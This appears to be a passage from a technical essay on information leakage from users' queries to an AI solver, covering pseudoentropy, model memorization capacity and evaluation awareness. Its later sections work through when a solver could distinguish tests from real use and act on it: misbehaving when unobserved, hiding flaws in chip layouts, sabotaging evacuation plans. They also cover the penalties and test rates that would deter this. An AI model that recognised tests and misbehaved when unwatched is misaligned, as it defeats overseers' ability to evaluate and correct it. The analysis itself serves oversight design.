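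Vadhan and Zheng connected the two approaches for short secrets, and Hu and Vadhan (2025) extend that work in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*. In the min-entropy version, a secret has k bits of pseudoentropy exactly when no efficient program can guess it with probability noticeably above 2^−k. In the Shannon version, pseudoentropy equals the real remaining entropy plus the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence that any efficient program can achieve between its predictions and the truth.

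A predictor's average loss is also the real remaining entropy plus this divergence. If the set contains all efficient predictors, the lowest loss with the query should therefore almost equal the pseudoentropy, and usable information is the prior entropy minus that loss. Hu and Vadhan prove one theorem that covers both versions with a single efficient function. In theory, then, the same predictor could be nearly the best both at guessing the goal once and at giving probabilities for all the goals.

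A long secret can be hard to predict but have almost no pseudoentropy. Suppose the solver receives a scrambled copy of a network file, made by a function that is easy to run but infeasible to reverse and that never gives two files the same copy. The solver can't reconstruct the file, but it can check whether a proposed file produces the copy. Only the true file passes this check, so the file has almost no pseudoentropy. *Fully Quantum Computational Entropies* (2025), which covers observers with quantum computers, finds that neither prediction-based entropy nor pseudoentropy is always the larger.

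Cryptographers also want their results to hold against every efficient program, including ones that nobody has written. They can prove this for an encryption scheme by assuming that some mathematical problem is hard, but no such proof exists for ordinary routing problems written by transit planners. An analyst who trains a few language models on those problems learns only how much models like these can extract.

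Leaks also add up differently when the observer has limited computing power. *Computational Notions of Quantum Min-Entropy* (2017) restates a rule that a short leak lowers pseudoentropy by at most its own length, and notes that the rule can't hold for long leaks. Suppose the solver has a random 1,000-bit plan encrypted with a 128-bit key, and later receives the key. Those 128 bits lower the plan's pseudoentropy from 1,000 bits to zero. By Shannon's measure, at least 872 bits had already leaked when the ciphertext arrived. An analyst who adds up the usable information in each message separately could therefore greatly underestimate what the solver can eventually read.

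### Which figure to report

Usable information is closer to what a particular solver learns. A limit based on counting possible queries would rule out almost any interface that accepts ordinary writing. Measuring with strong predictors, however, can show that one such interface reveals much more about users' goals to current solvers than another does.

Usable information can still overestimate how much the solver currently learns about its users' goals. It is based on the best predictor in the set, which the analyst finds by training on problems labelled with those goals. A solver that has never seen such labels may have no way to find that predictor, even if it could run it.

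The measured figure can also be too low because, as Frey and Ethayarajh point out, training a large language model is not guaranteed to find the best predictor. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of usable information approach the true value as the sample grows, with an error that depends on how complex the set of predictors is. But they assume that the analyst finds the best predictor for the sample, and their error bound is loose. For 10,000 streams and predictors that never give a goal a probability below 1 percent, one of the bound's two terms is already 0.36 bits.

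The information-theoretic limit remains valid as solvers improve. This matters most when somebody keeps the queries, since a better solver can learn more from them years later. In *MosaicLeaks*, a stronger observer inferred far more about what agents were researching from their web queries than the usual observer did. If operators approve an interface because today's solver can't extract users' goals, and then store the transcripts, their approval also depends on what later solvers can do.

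| Decision | Figure to report |
|---|---|
| Whether today's solver may receive a batch of problems that nobody will keep | Usable information, measured with the strongest predictors the analyst can train |
| Whether to store transcripts or give them to later solvers | The information-theoretic limit |
| Whether to add a program that rewrites problems | Both, since rewriting can lower the limit and raise what the solver can use |
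| Which of two interfaces to adopt | Refinement if one refines the other, otherwise usable information for several different observers |

A report of usable information should name the solver, how long it was allowed to reason, and the data used to train the predictors. If any of these changes, the analyst has to measure again.

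## Using the solver's memory as a ceiling

The limits on a query stream assume that the solver remembers every problem it receives. A solver that keeps only part of the stream can retain no more information about its users' goals than its storage can hold, however long the stream becomes. Its storage capacity is therefore a second limit, which doesn't depend on what the users send.

Suppose the solver turns the stream into a memory, such as a written note or a change to its parameters (the numbers that a neural network adjusts in training), and then loses the stream. The goal affects the memory only through the queries, so the memory is a processed version of the stream, and processing can't add to a leak. A memory of k bits also has only 2^k possible states, so by the counting rule for interfaces it can't reveal more than k bits. Together these give the retention inequality:

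bits retained about the goal ≤ min(bits the queries delivered, bits the memory can hold)

The ceiling holds for both Shannon and min-entropy leakage, under any prior. After 20 queries in the four-goal example, the solver names the goal correctly 94 percent of the time. If it then keeps only a one-bit note, its chance of naming the goal correctly is at most 50 percent, because one bit can at most double the 25 percent chance it started with.

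The solver may retain less information about the goal than its queries deliver or its memory can hold. In the example, one query delivers 1 bit and a one-bit note can hold 1 bit. But the best one-bit note, which records whether the query was a placement problem, retains only 0.81 bits about the goal.

*Min-entropy leakage of channels in cascade* (Espinoza and Smith, 2012) shows that when the output of one channel becomes the input of another, the second channel's min-capacity limits what the pair can leak, but its min-entropy leakage does not. For example, the placement note leaks 0.65 bits about which problem the user sent but 0.81 bits about the goal. The analyst should therefore use the size of the memory as the ceiling, not a measurement of how much the memory reveals about the queries.

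The memory includes everything that lasts from one session to the next, such as logs and files the solver has written. It must also include any answers that users keep and later send back, unless the analyst counts those as part of the new queries. The limit covers only what the solver carries over from earlier sessions. A solver that starts with a four-bit note and receives five queries, each of one of three kinds, could have up to 4 + 7.9 = 11.9 bits of information about its users.

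### How many bits a parameter can store

The size of a solver's parameter file strictly limits how much it can store about its users' goals. Parameters usually take 16 or 32 bits each, but training doesn't use all of that space, so researchers have measured how much it uses.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that gives a string probability p can compress it to log2(1/p) bits. If a trained model compresses a string to 200 bits, it must have stored the other 504 during training, because random strings have no patterns to learn. The researchers added up the savings over all the strings and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets. The total rose to a plateau, which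 they took as the model's capacity.

The plateau was at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. In a further test, the number of strings was fixed and their length varied. The amount the model stored was close to the smaller of the information in the data and the estimated capacity, with an average error of 1.7 percent. The retention inequality would give this pattern if both limits were nearly exact.

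Memorization is harder to measure in ordinary text, because a model can predict a sentence well without having stored it. For example, a model that gives the right value for 2^100 may have seen the answer or worked it out. Morris and colleagues therefore counted text as memorized only to the extent that the trained model compressed it better than a reference model trained on much more text. They call the rest generalization. As the training data grew, memorization rose until the model was full, then fell as the model replaced details of particular passages with general patterns. With enough data, the model completed passages from its training set no more often than passages it had never seen.

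A solver that memorizes little may still learn a lot about its users. For example, one trained on many query streams might retain none of them but learn that transit planners mostly send routing problems. This is generalization, which the solver needs to infer the next user's goal.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) give an earlier, lower estimate in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models on invented biographies and calculated the fewest bits a model would need to answer questions as accurately as the trained model did. They found about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Storing each parameter in 8 bits after training left the capacity unchanged, but storing it in 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Their estimate counts facts the model could use to answer questions, which is a stricter test than compressing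 a string it has already seen.

Papers from 2026 give different figures for how much a model can store per parameter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used random strings to measure the capacity of adapters, which are small sets of new parameters trained on top of a frozen model. The adapters on their smallest model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. When they retrained all of that model's parameters, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter, about as much as Morris and colleagues found for models trained from scratch. Its earlier training on ordinary text had therefore not used up the room for new data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement with random labels on another family of models and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

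In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest model that could memorize a given number of random facts, and tuned the training much more thoroughly than earlier studies. Counting every parameter, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the larger datasets, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li. The capacity appears much higher if the vocabulary table is left out. The number of facts grew exponentially with the model's width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each word. At the largest size, the model held 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, with only 4,617 parameters outside the table. That would be about 152 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the vocabulary table, which contained 99 percent of the parameters.

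All these figures are lower bounds on what the parameters could hold, because a better training method might store more. Tan and colleagues' measurements still rose 2 to 7 percent each time they doubled the length of training. An analyst who wants a guarantee therefore has to use the file size, and can use 3.6 bits per parameter only as an estimate.

### Where the ceiling binds

The next table applies both figures to several kinds of memory, assuming 16-bit parameters and a 50,000-token vocabulary for notes. The last column uses the estimate for parameters and the strict limit for notes.

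| What lasts between sessions | Estimate at 3.6 bits per parameter | Strict limit | Users whose two-bit goals would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with 8 billion parameters | 3.6 gigabytes | 16 gigabytes | 14 billion |
| An adapter with 40 million parameters | 18 megabytes | 80 megabytes | 72 million |
| An adapter with 1,000 parameters | 3,600 bits | 16,000 bits | 1,800 |
| A note of 20 tokens | – | 312 bits | 156 |
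| A choice among 16 set phrases | – | 4 bits | 2 |

The ceiling is useless for a whole model, since an 8-billion-parameter model has room for the goals of more people than are alive. An ordinary adapter offers no protection either. Tan and colleagues calculate that a common type, with about 40 million parameters on a 7-billion-parameter model, could hold 10 megabytes at 2 bits per parameter.

The ceiling may be low enough to matter for an adapter with 1,000 parameters. The figure of 3,600 bits is an extrapolation, because the smallest adapter that Tan and colleagues tested had about 12,000 parameters. That adapter stored 2.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.4 for one sixteen times as large, so a 1,000-parameter adapter may well hold less than 3,600 bits. It can still store some information, since *Memorization for Good* (2023) found that a small pretrained model with 1,000 adjustable parameters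 could memorize random sequences of bytes perfectly.

If 10,000 users with independent goals have used the solver, 3,600 bits is an average of 0.36 bits per user. This average limits individual users' exposure only loosely. If the solver knew every goal when it wrote the memory, it could store 1,800 of them exactly and guess the rest, which would make it right for about 39 percent of users. A more efficient code, which stores every goal with some errors, could raise this to about 58 percent. The solver could instead use the whole memory to record 36 bits about each of 100 users and nothing about the other 9,900.

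A short note gives a firmer guarantee, because its limit doesn't depend on how training works. If the secret is one of a million equally likely projects and the solver keeps only one of 16 phrases, its chance of naming the project from the note is at most 16 in a million, however many queries it received. The guarantee fails if the solver can also choose when to write the note or how many notes to leave, unless the analyst counts those choices too. Someone who keeps every version of the note has more memory than the solver, and gains four more bits each session.

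### Which facts the memory keeps

A capacity in bits per parameter is an average over everything the model stored, so it doesn't show whether that includes a particular user's goal. Morris and colleagues found that, in real text, the passages with the rarest words tended to be the best memorized. Their model was trained mostly on English text, but 17 of the 20 passages it memorized best contained text in other languages. It could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. A solver may likewise remember a client whose queries involve unusual notation or an unusual project, even if it retains almost nothing about the average client.

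The mix of training data also affects how much a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk and presented each useful fact 100 times, the model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. When they added a special marker to the start of the useful passages, it stored half as much as it did without the junk. A client's name at the top of every problem might act as such a marker and make the solver retain more about that client.

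Tan and colleagues tested directly whether training would store particular secrets. They trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters to look up fields in personnel records, and planted 36 random eight-digit identifiers among the training answers. The identifiers contained about 950 bits in total, while the adapter had room for millions. How much it stored depended on how often each identifier appeared:

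| Appearances in the training data | Bits stored, out of 26.4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 23.8 |

These figures are for supervised training, which shows the model the correct answers. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for producing a correct answer, the model stored none of the identifiers because it never guessed one. On an arithmetic task, where the model often answered correctly, it stored about a third as much information about its training examples with reinforcement learning as with supervised training.

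Using reinforcement learning to train a solver on its users' reactions may not be safe, because each training update depends on the problem as well as the reward, and the problem carries information about the user's goal. A yes-or-no reward provides at most one bit per answer, but that limit applies only to the reward. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that this kind of training needs very little capacity. The experiment by Tan and colleagues doesn't show how much reinforcement learning would store about the problems, because its secrets were answers for the model to produce.

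### Why a few stored bits can mean a great deal

How useful a memory is to the solver depends on what else the solver knows. If a solver has read the public documents for 1,024 transit projects, a ten-bit note identifying a user's project is enough to give it the route, the budget and the names of the people involved. A solver that knows only mathematics would have to store those details itself, and a 300-token description could take up to 4,700 bits. The retention inequality holds in both cases. The first solver has learned only ten bits from its users, but it can use those bits to identify which of the things it already knows apply to them.

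The same effect reduces the memory needed to store familiar material. In *Memorization for Good*, language models memorized news more easily than medical abstracts, and medical abstracts more easily than random words, because the news was closest to what they had already learned. In the four-goal example, a solver that knows 70 percent of users are planning transit needs only 1.36 bits per user, so a memory of 3,600 bits would hold the goals of about 2,650 users instead of 1,800.

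General knowledge about the users can also take very little memory. If the solver knows that every probability in the four-goal channel is a multiple of a quarter, each row has only 15 possible values, and the whole table takes less than 16 bits. Once the solver has stored the table, each new user's first problem raises its chance of guessing that user's goal from 25 to 50 percent. The memory contains nothing about the new user, so the retention inequality doesn't limit this gain, and only the limits on the channel apply.

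Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, show that a small update can have a large effect. They used reinforcement learning to train 13 parameters of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total, added to an open language model with about 7 billion parameters. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40 to 50 percent, compared with 55 percent when every parameter was trained. Their headline result is a rise from 76 to 91 percent on a test of school word problems, but one of their tables gives the original model's score on that test as 88 percent. Either way, 208 bits can't contain a method for solving mathematics problems, so the update must mainly have changed how the model used abilities it already had.

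*Bits That Count* proposes separating new learning from the expression of existing knowledge by measuring how many bits of predictive information a model absorbs when trained on new data. An analyst could apply this to a solver trained on its users' queries. If the solver became much better at predicting their goals after absorbing only a few bits, it must have had most of its knowledge about people before the first query.

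## Judging how many bits are too many

A ten-bit leak can be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the solver could do without those bits. To judge a leak, the analyst has to convert its size in bits into the chance that the solver succeeds at something harmful, or into what the solver would gain by trying.

### What ten bits allow

If the channel from users' goals to queries has a min-capacity of k bits, a query can multiply the solver's chance of success at any fixed aim by at most 2^k. Ten bits is a factor of 1,024, so a chance of one in a billion rises to at most about one in a million. This is the Miracle Theorem of Alvim and colleagues with a gain of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It covers any aim whose success depends only on the solver's action and the users' goal, such as guessing the goal or getting a flawed plan approved. If success also depends on something else about the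 users, such as who they are, the secret has to include that as well as the goal.

Suppose the interface offers 1,024 templates. A solver that sees no query could pick a template at random and do whatever it would have done on receiving it. It picks the user's actual template once in 1,024 tries on average, so it succeeds at least 1/1,024 as often as it would with the query. Seeing the query can therefore multiply its chance of success by at most 1,024. For other channels, the solver picks each query with probability proportional to its column maximum (the query's highest probability under any user goal), and the sum of these maxima replaces 1,024.

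What the limit is worth depends on the starting chance:

| Chance of success without a query | Limit after 1 bit | Limit after 10 bits | Limit after 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | two in a billion | one in a million | one in a thousand |
| One in a million | two in a million | one in a thousand | none |
| One in a thousand | two in a thousand | none | none |
| One in four | one in two | none | none |

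If the starting chance is s and the analyst will accept a risk of t, the channel can have a min-capacity of up to log2(t/s) bits. For a starting chance of one in a billion and an acceptable risk of one in ten thousand, the limit is 16.6 bits.

### When the starting chance is high

The starting chance is the solver's chance of success if it takes its best action without a query, which may be much higher than a random action's. If a vague, flattering summary gets one flawed plan in twenty past any reviewer, a leak of 4.3 bits is enough to raise the limit on the solver's chance of success to 100%. A solver that knows a lot about people probably starts with a higher chance. Keeping it ignorant of people lowers that starting chance, and narrowing the interface limits how far a query can multiply it.

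Similarly, identifying one person among eight billion takes 33 bits. A solver with ten of those bits would still have at most a one in eight million chance of naming the right person. But ten bits could identify the client of a solver that knows it serves only 1,000 organisations.

The most worrying thing a solver could learn may take only one bit, whether it is being tested. A solver in the sandbox from *Thoughts on Human Models* could recognise the test without knowing any psychology, since a map would show that the invented city doesn't exist.

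### Whether models can tell tests from real use

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 language models distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. They collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of ordinary use, including both conversations and records of AI agents at work. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange came from a benchmark or a live service. The transcript's score was the share of answers in which the model judged it to be an evaluation. The researchers used a fifth of the data to choose questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another.

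They report the result as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation scores higher than a randomly chosen real transcript, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. According to Li and colleagues, scores on a 2025 benchmark by Joe Needham and others, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents.

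AUROC puts bounds on how often a solver can correctly tell tests from real use, though it is not itself that success rate. Suppose tests and real use are equally likely, the solver guesses from the score, and a higher score is always stronger evidence of a test. If the AUROC is A, the best guessing rule has a success rate between 1 − √((1 − A)/2) and A. The min-capacity is the base-2 logarithm of twice that success rate.

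| AUROC | Chance of guessing correctly, from 50% | Min-capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 (lowest of the 12 models) | 65–76% | 0.39–0.60 bits |
| 0.83 (2025 benchmark, all transcripts) | 71–83% | 0.50–0.73 bits |
| 0.89 (highest of the 12 models) | 77–89% | 0.61–0.83 bits |
| 0.95 (2025 benchmark, agents) | 84–95% | 0.75–0.93 bits |

These scores may be too high for a solver in ordinary use. The evaluations were mostly short questions and answers, while more of the real transcripts were coding sessions, so a model could partly tell them apart by subject. The real transcripts also came from public sources, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Writing style affected the scores too. In a separate experiment, six models each judged real transcripts written by all six, and all of them rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11 percent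 of the variation in scores.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, because a model that can't make the distinction when asked is unlikely to make it on its own. But this assumes the models answer honestly, which the researchers didn't test. Each score is also only a lower bound on what the transcripts reveal.

Researchers can also look for what a model has detected in its internal activity, instead of asking it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this with six open-weight models. They took pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator, and found the direction in each model's internal activity that separated them. They then used this direction to sort real conversations from benchmark questions. The AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer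 of each model, but choosing that layer after seeing the results inflates the score, and conversations differ from benchmark questions in more than their purpose.

Another language model read the models' answers to 1,000 benchmark questions and found no sign that they mentioned being tested in at least 93.9 percent of answers from every model. The internal signal shared less than 0.06 bits of information with that model's findings. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity towards the evaluation side, the models mentioned tests more often, so the signal can affect what they write. An overseer who only reads a solver's answers could therefore miss that it has recognised a test.

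Some models recognise what a test is for, as well as that they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the precise purpose of an alignment test. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

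### What one bit is worth

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) measures the value of information by considering a gambler who receives a noisy tip before each bet. If the odds are fair, meaning that they match the probabilities of the outcomes, the maximum growth rate of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the tips carry information. At one bit per bet, the money can double each time.

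Suppose the solver could bet on each new user's goal in the four-goal example, at fair odds that return four dollars for each dollar bet on the right goal. After seeing a placement problem, it would bet three quarters of its money on chip layout and a quarter on testing. Its money would triple if the user is a chip designer and stay the same if the user is a tester. One query leaks 0.52 bits by Shannon's measure, so over many users its money would typically double about every two bets. Without queries, its money wouldn't grow.

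A solver could profit in this way only if it had many chances to act and could reinvest what it won. Kelly's gambler also never risks losing everything. If one failed test meant permanent shutdown, a solver with the same priorities would wait as long as there was any chance it was being tested. In the four-goal example it would wait forever, because testers sometimes send each kind of problem, so no stream of problems can rule out a test.

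Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how much a controller can reduce the uncertainty in a system by observing it first. Their limit is

reduction with observation ≤ largest reduction without observation + bits observed

In their example, a system is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. Without observing the state, the controller can't make the outcome any more certain. If it observes the state, which takes one bit, it can always produce a 0. The same applies to a solver whose reviewers are equally likely to want a cheap plan or a fast one. Without information about the reviewers, the solver has its plan rejected by half of them. With one bit about each reviewer, it can get every plan approved, which removes one bit of uncertainty about the verdict. The limit is the same whether the plan is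 harmless or dangerous.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, conjectured something similar about influence. He measured a system's influence by how many bits somebody could learn from the outcome about a target assigned to the system at random, and asked whether observing one more bit can add at most one bit of influence. It can add more. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) reports that one bit can unlock "arbitrarily many", using a rule that works like a lock.

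Suppose a system accepts a million-bit message only from someone who enters the right 50-bit password. A sender who doesn't know the password has about a billionth of a bit of influence on average, and one who does has a million bits. If the password were only one bit long, guessing would give about 500,000 bits of influence on average, and learning that bit would add another 500,000. The gain from learning it would be larger if the message were longer.

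This doesn't contradict the 2^k limit. The chance of getting any chosen message accepted rises from 2^−50 to 1, a factor of 2^50, which is the most that 50 bits allow. How much the sender gains by opening the lock depends on the length of the message, and the gain could be any size.

The lock restricts how Touchette and Lloyd's limit can be read. Suppose the system stores a million random bits, and anyone with the password can set them all to zero. A controller that learns the 50-bit password can then remove a million bits of uncertainty, while one without it can remove almost none. The limit holds only if "largest reduction without observation" means the largest from any starting distribution, including one in which the password is certain. The limit then follows from a point that Touchette and Lloyd make in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*: a controller that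 has observed something is in the same position as one that hasn't, but with a different starting distribution. Each such controller can reduce uncertainty by at most that largest amount, and the rest of the reduction comes from the observation itself.

The value of a bit therefore depends on the stakes, which the analyst specifies in the gain function. In the act-or-wait example, a query is worth 1/8 as much to the solver as a successful act. If a successful act is worth $1,000, the query is worth $125. If a successful act gives the solver control of a power grid, the query is worth an eighth of the value of that control.

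### Finding the threshold

No fixed number of bits separates safe leaks from dangerous ones, but an analyst can work out a threshold for each harmful action:

1. List the harmful actions the solver could take, such as sabotaging a plan or misbehaving when nobody is checking.
2. For each, name the condition under which it pays, and write down the solver's gain G if the condition holds and its loss L if it doesn't. Waiting scores 0.
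3. Find the posterior at which the action becomes worthwhile. The expected gain is positive when the probability of the condition is above L / (G + L).
4. Check whether any query, or any stream of the permitted length, can raise the probability that far.
5. If one can, work out how often it happens and how much damage the action would do, then change the interface, the tests or the penalty.

For the fourth step it is easiest to use odds, the probability of the condition divided by the probability that it is false:

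odds after the query = odds before × P(query | condition) / P(query | no condition)

In the act-or-wait game, the solver acts only if the chance of a test is below 1/5, so the odds of real use must be more than 4 to 1. The odds start at 3 to 1, so a query has to be more than 4/3 times as likely in real use as in a test. A routing problem is twice as likely in real use, so the solver acts.

The next table shows the procedure applied to this action and two others, with invented gains and losses. The last three columns give the highest probability the condition can reach after one, two or three queries.

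| Harmful action | Gain, loss | Probability needed | One query | Two queries | Three queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehave in real use | 1, 4 | above 80% | 86% | 93% | 97% |
| Hide a flaw in a chip layout | 1, 5 | above 83% | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| Sabotage an evacuation plan | 1, 1 | above 50% | 40% | 44% | 53% |

With a limit of one query per user, misbehaving in real use is the only attack that is worthwhile for the solver. Hiding a flaw in a chip layout becomes worthwhile after two placement problems. Sabotaging an evacuation plan becomes worthwhile after two scheduling problems and one routing problem, a combination that about 18 percent of users send. The min-capacities of these query streams don't show where the thresholds lie.

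Since nobody knows the solver's real gains and losses, the analyst can instead calculate how large a penalty would make misbehaving in real use unprofitable, even after the most favourable stream. After one query, the loss from being caught would have to be at least 6 times the gain from a successful act, rising to 14 times after two queries and 36 times after three. The overseers can then consider whether being shut down would plausibly be that large a loss for the solver.

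The overseers could also run more tests. If the penalty stays at 4, they can keep the solver waiting after one query by making tests a third of all users instead of a quarter. To keep it waiting after two queries, tests would have to be 54 percent of users, and after three, 75 percent. Making the tests harder to recognise would probably take less effort, for example by replaying whole streams from real users. Copying only the overall mix of problems disguises a test for a single query but not over a long stream.

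Adding noise to the interface also helps at first. If the interface passes on the true kind of problem half the time and each of the other two kinds a quarter of the time, one routing problem lowers the chance of a test only to 22 percent, and the solver waits. After two routing problems the chance is 18.5 percent, and the solver acts. A guarantee that holds for any list of goals requires that no query be more than 4/3 times as likely under one goal as under another, which is an ε of about 0.29 in local differential privacy. With three queries, each would need an ε of about 0.1.

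Analysts rarely have a channel table for real users, but they can use a measured AUROC for the fourth step. If the AUROC is A, then at some cutoff the verdict "this looks real" is at least 1 / √(2 × (1 − A)) times as likely for a real transcript as for a test. The lowest AUROC in EvalDetectBench, 0.76, gives a factor of 1.44, which is more than 4/3. If a quarter of transcripts were tests, that verdict would lower the chance that a transcript is a test to at most 19 percent, and a solver with these gains would act.

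For the best model, at 0.89, the factor is at least 2.1, so tests would have to make up at least 35 percent of transcripts to keep such a solver waiting. A solver that receives only bare technical problems would have less evidence than these models did. But the models had to judge each transcript separately, while a solver that remembers a user's earlier problems can combine evidence from all of them.
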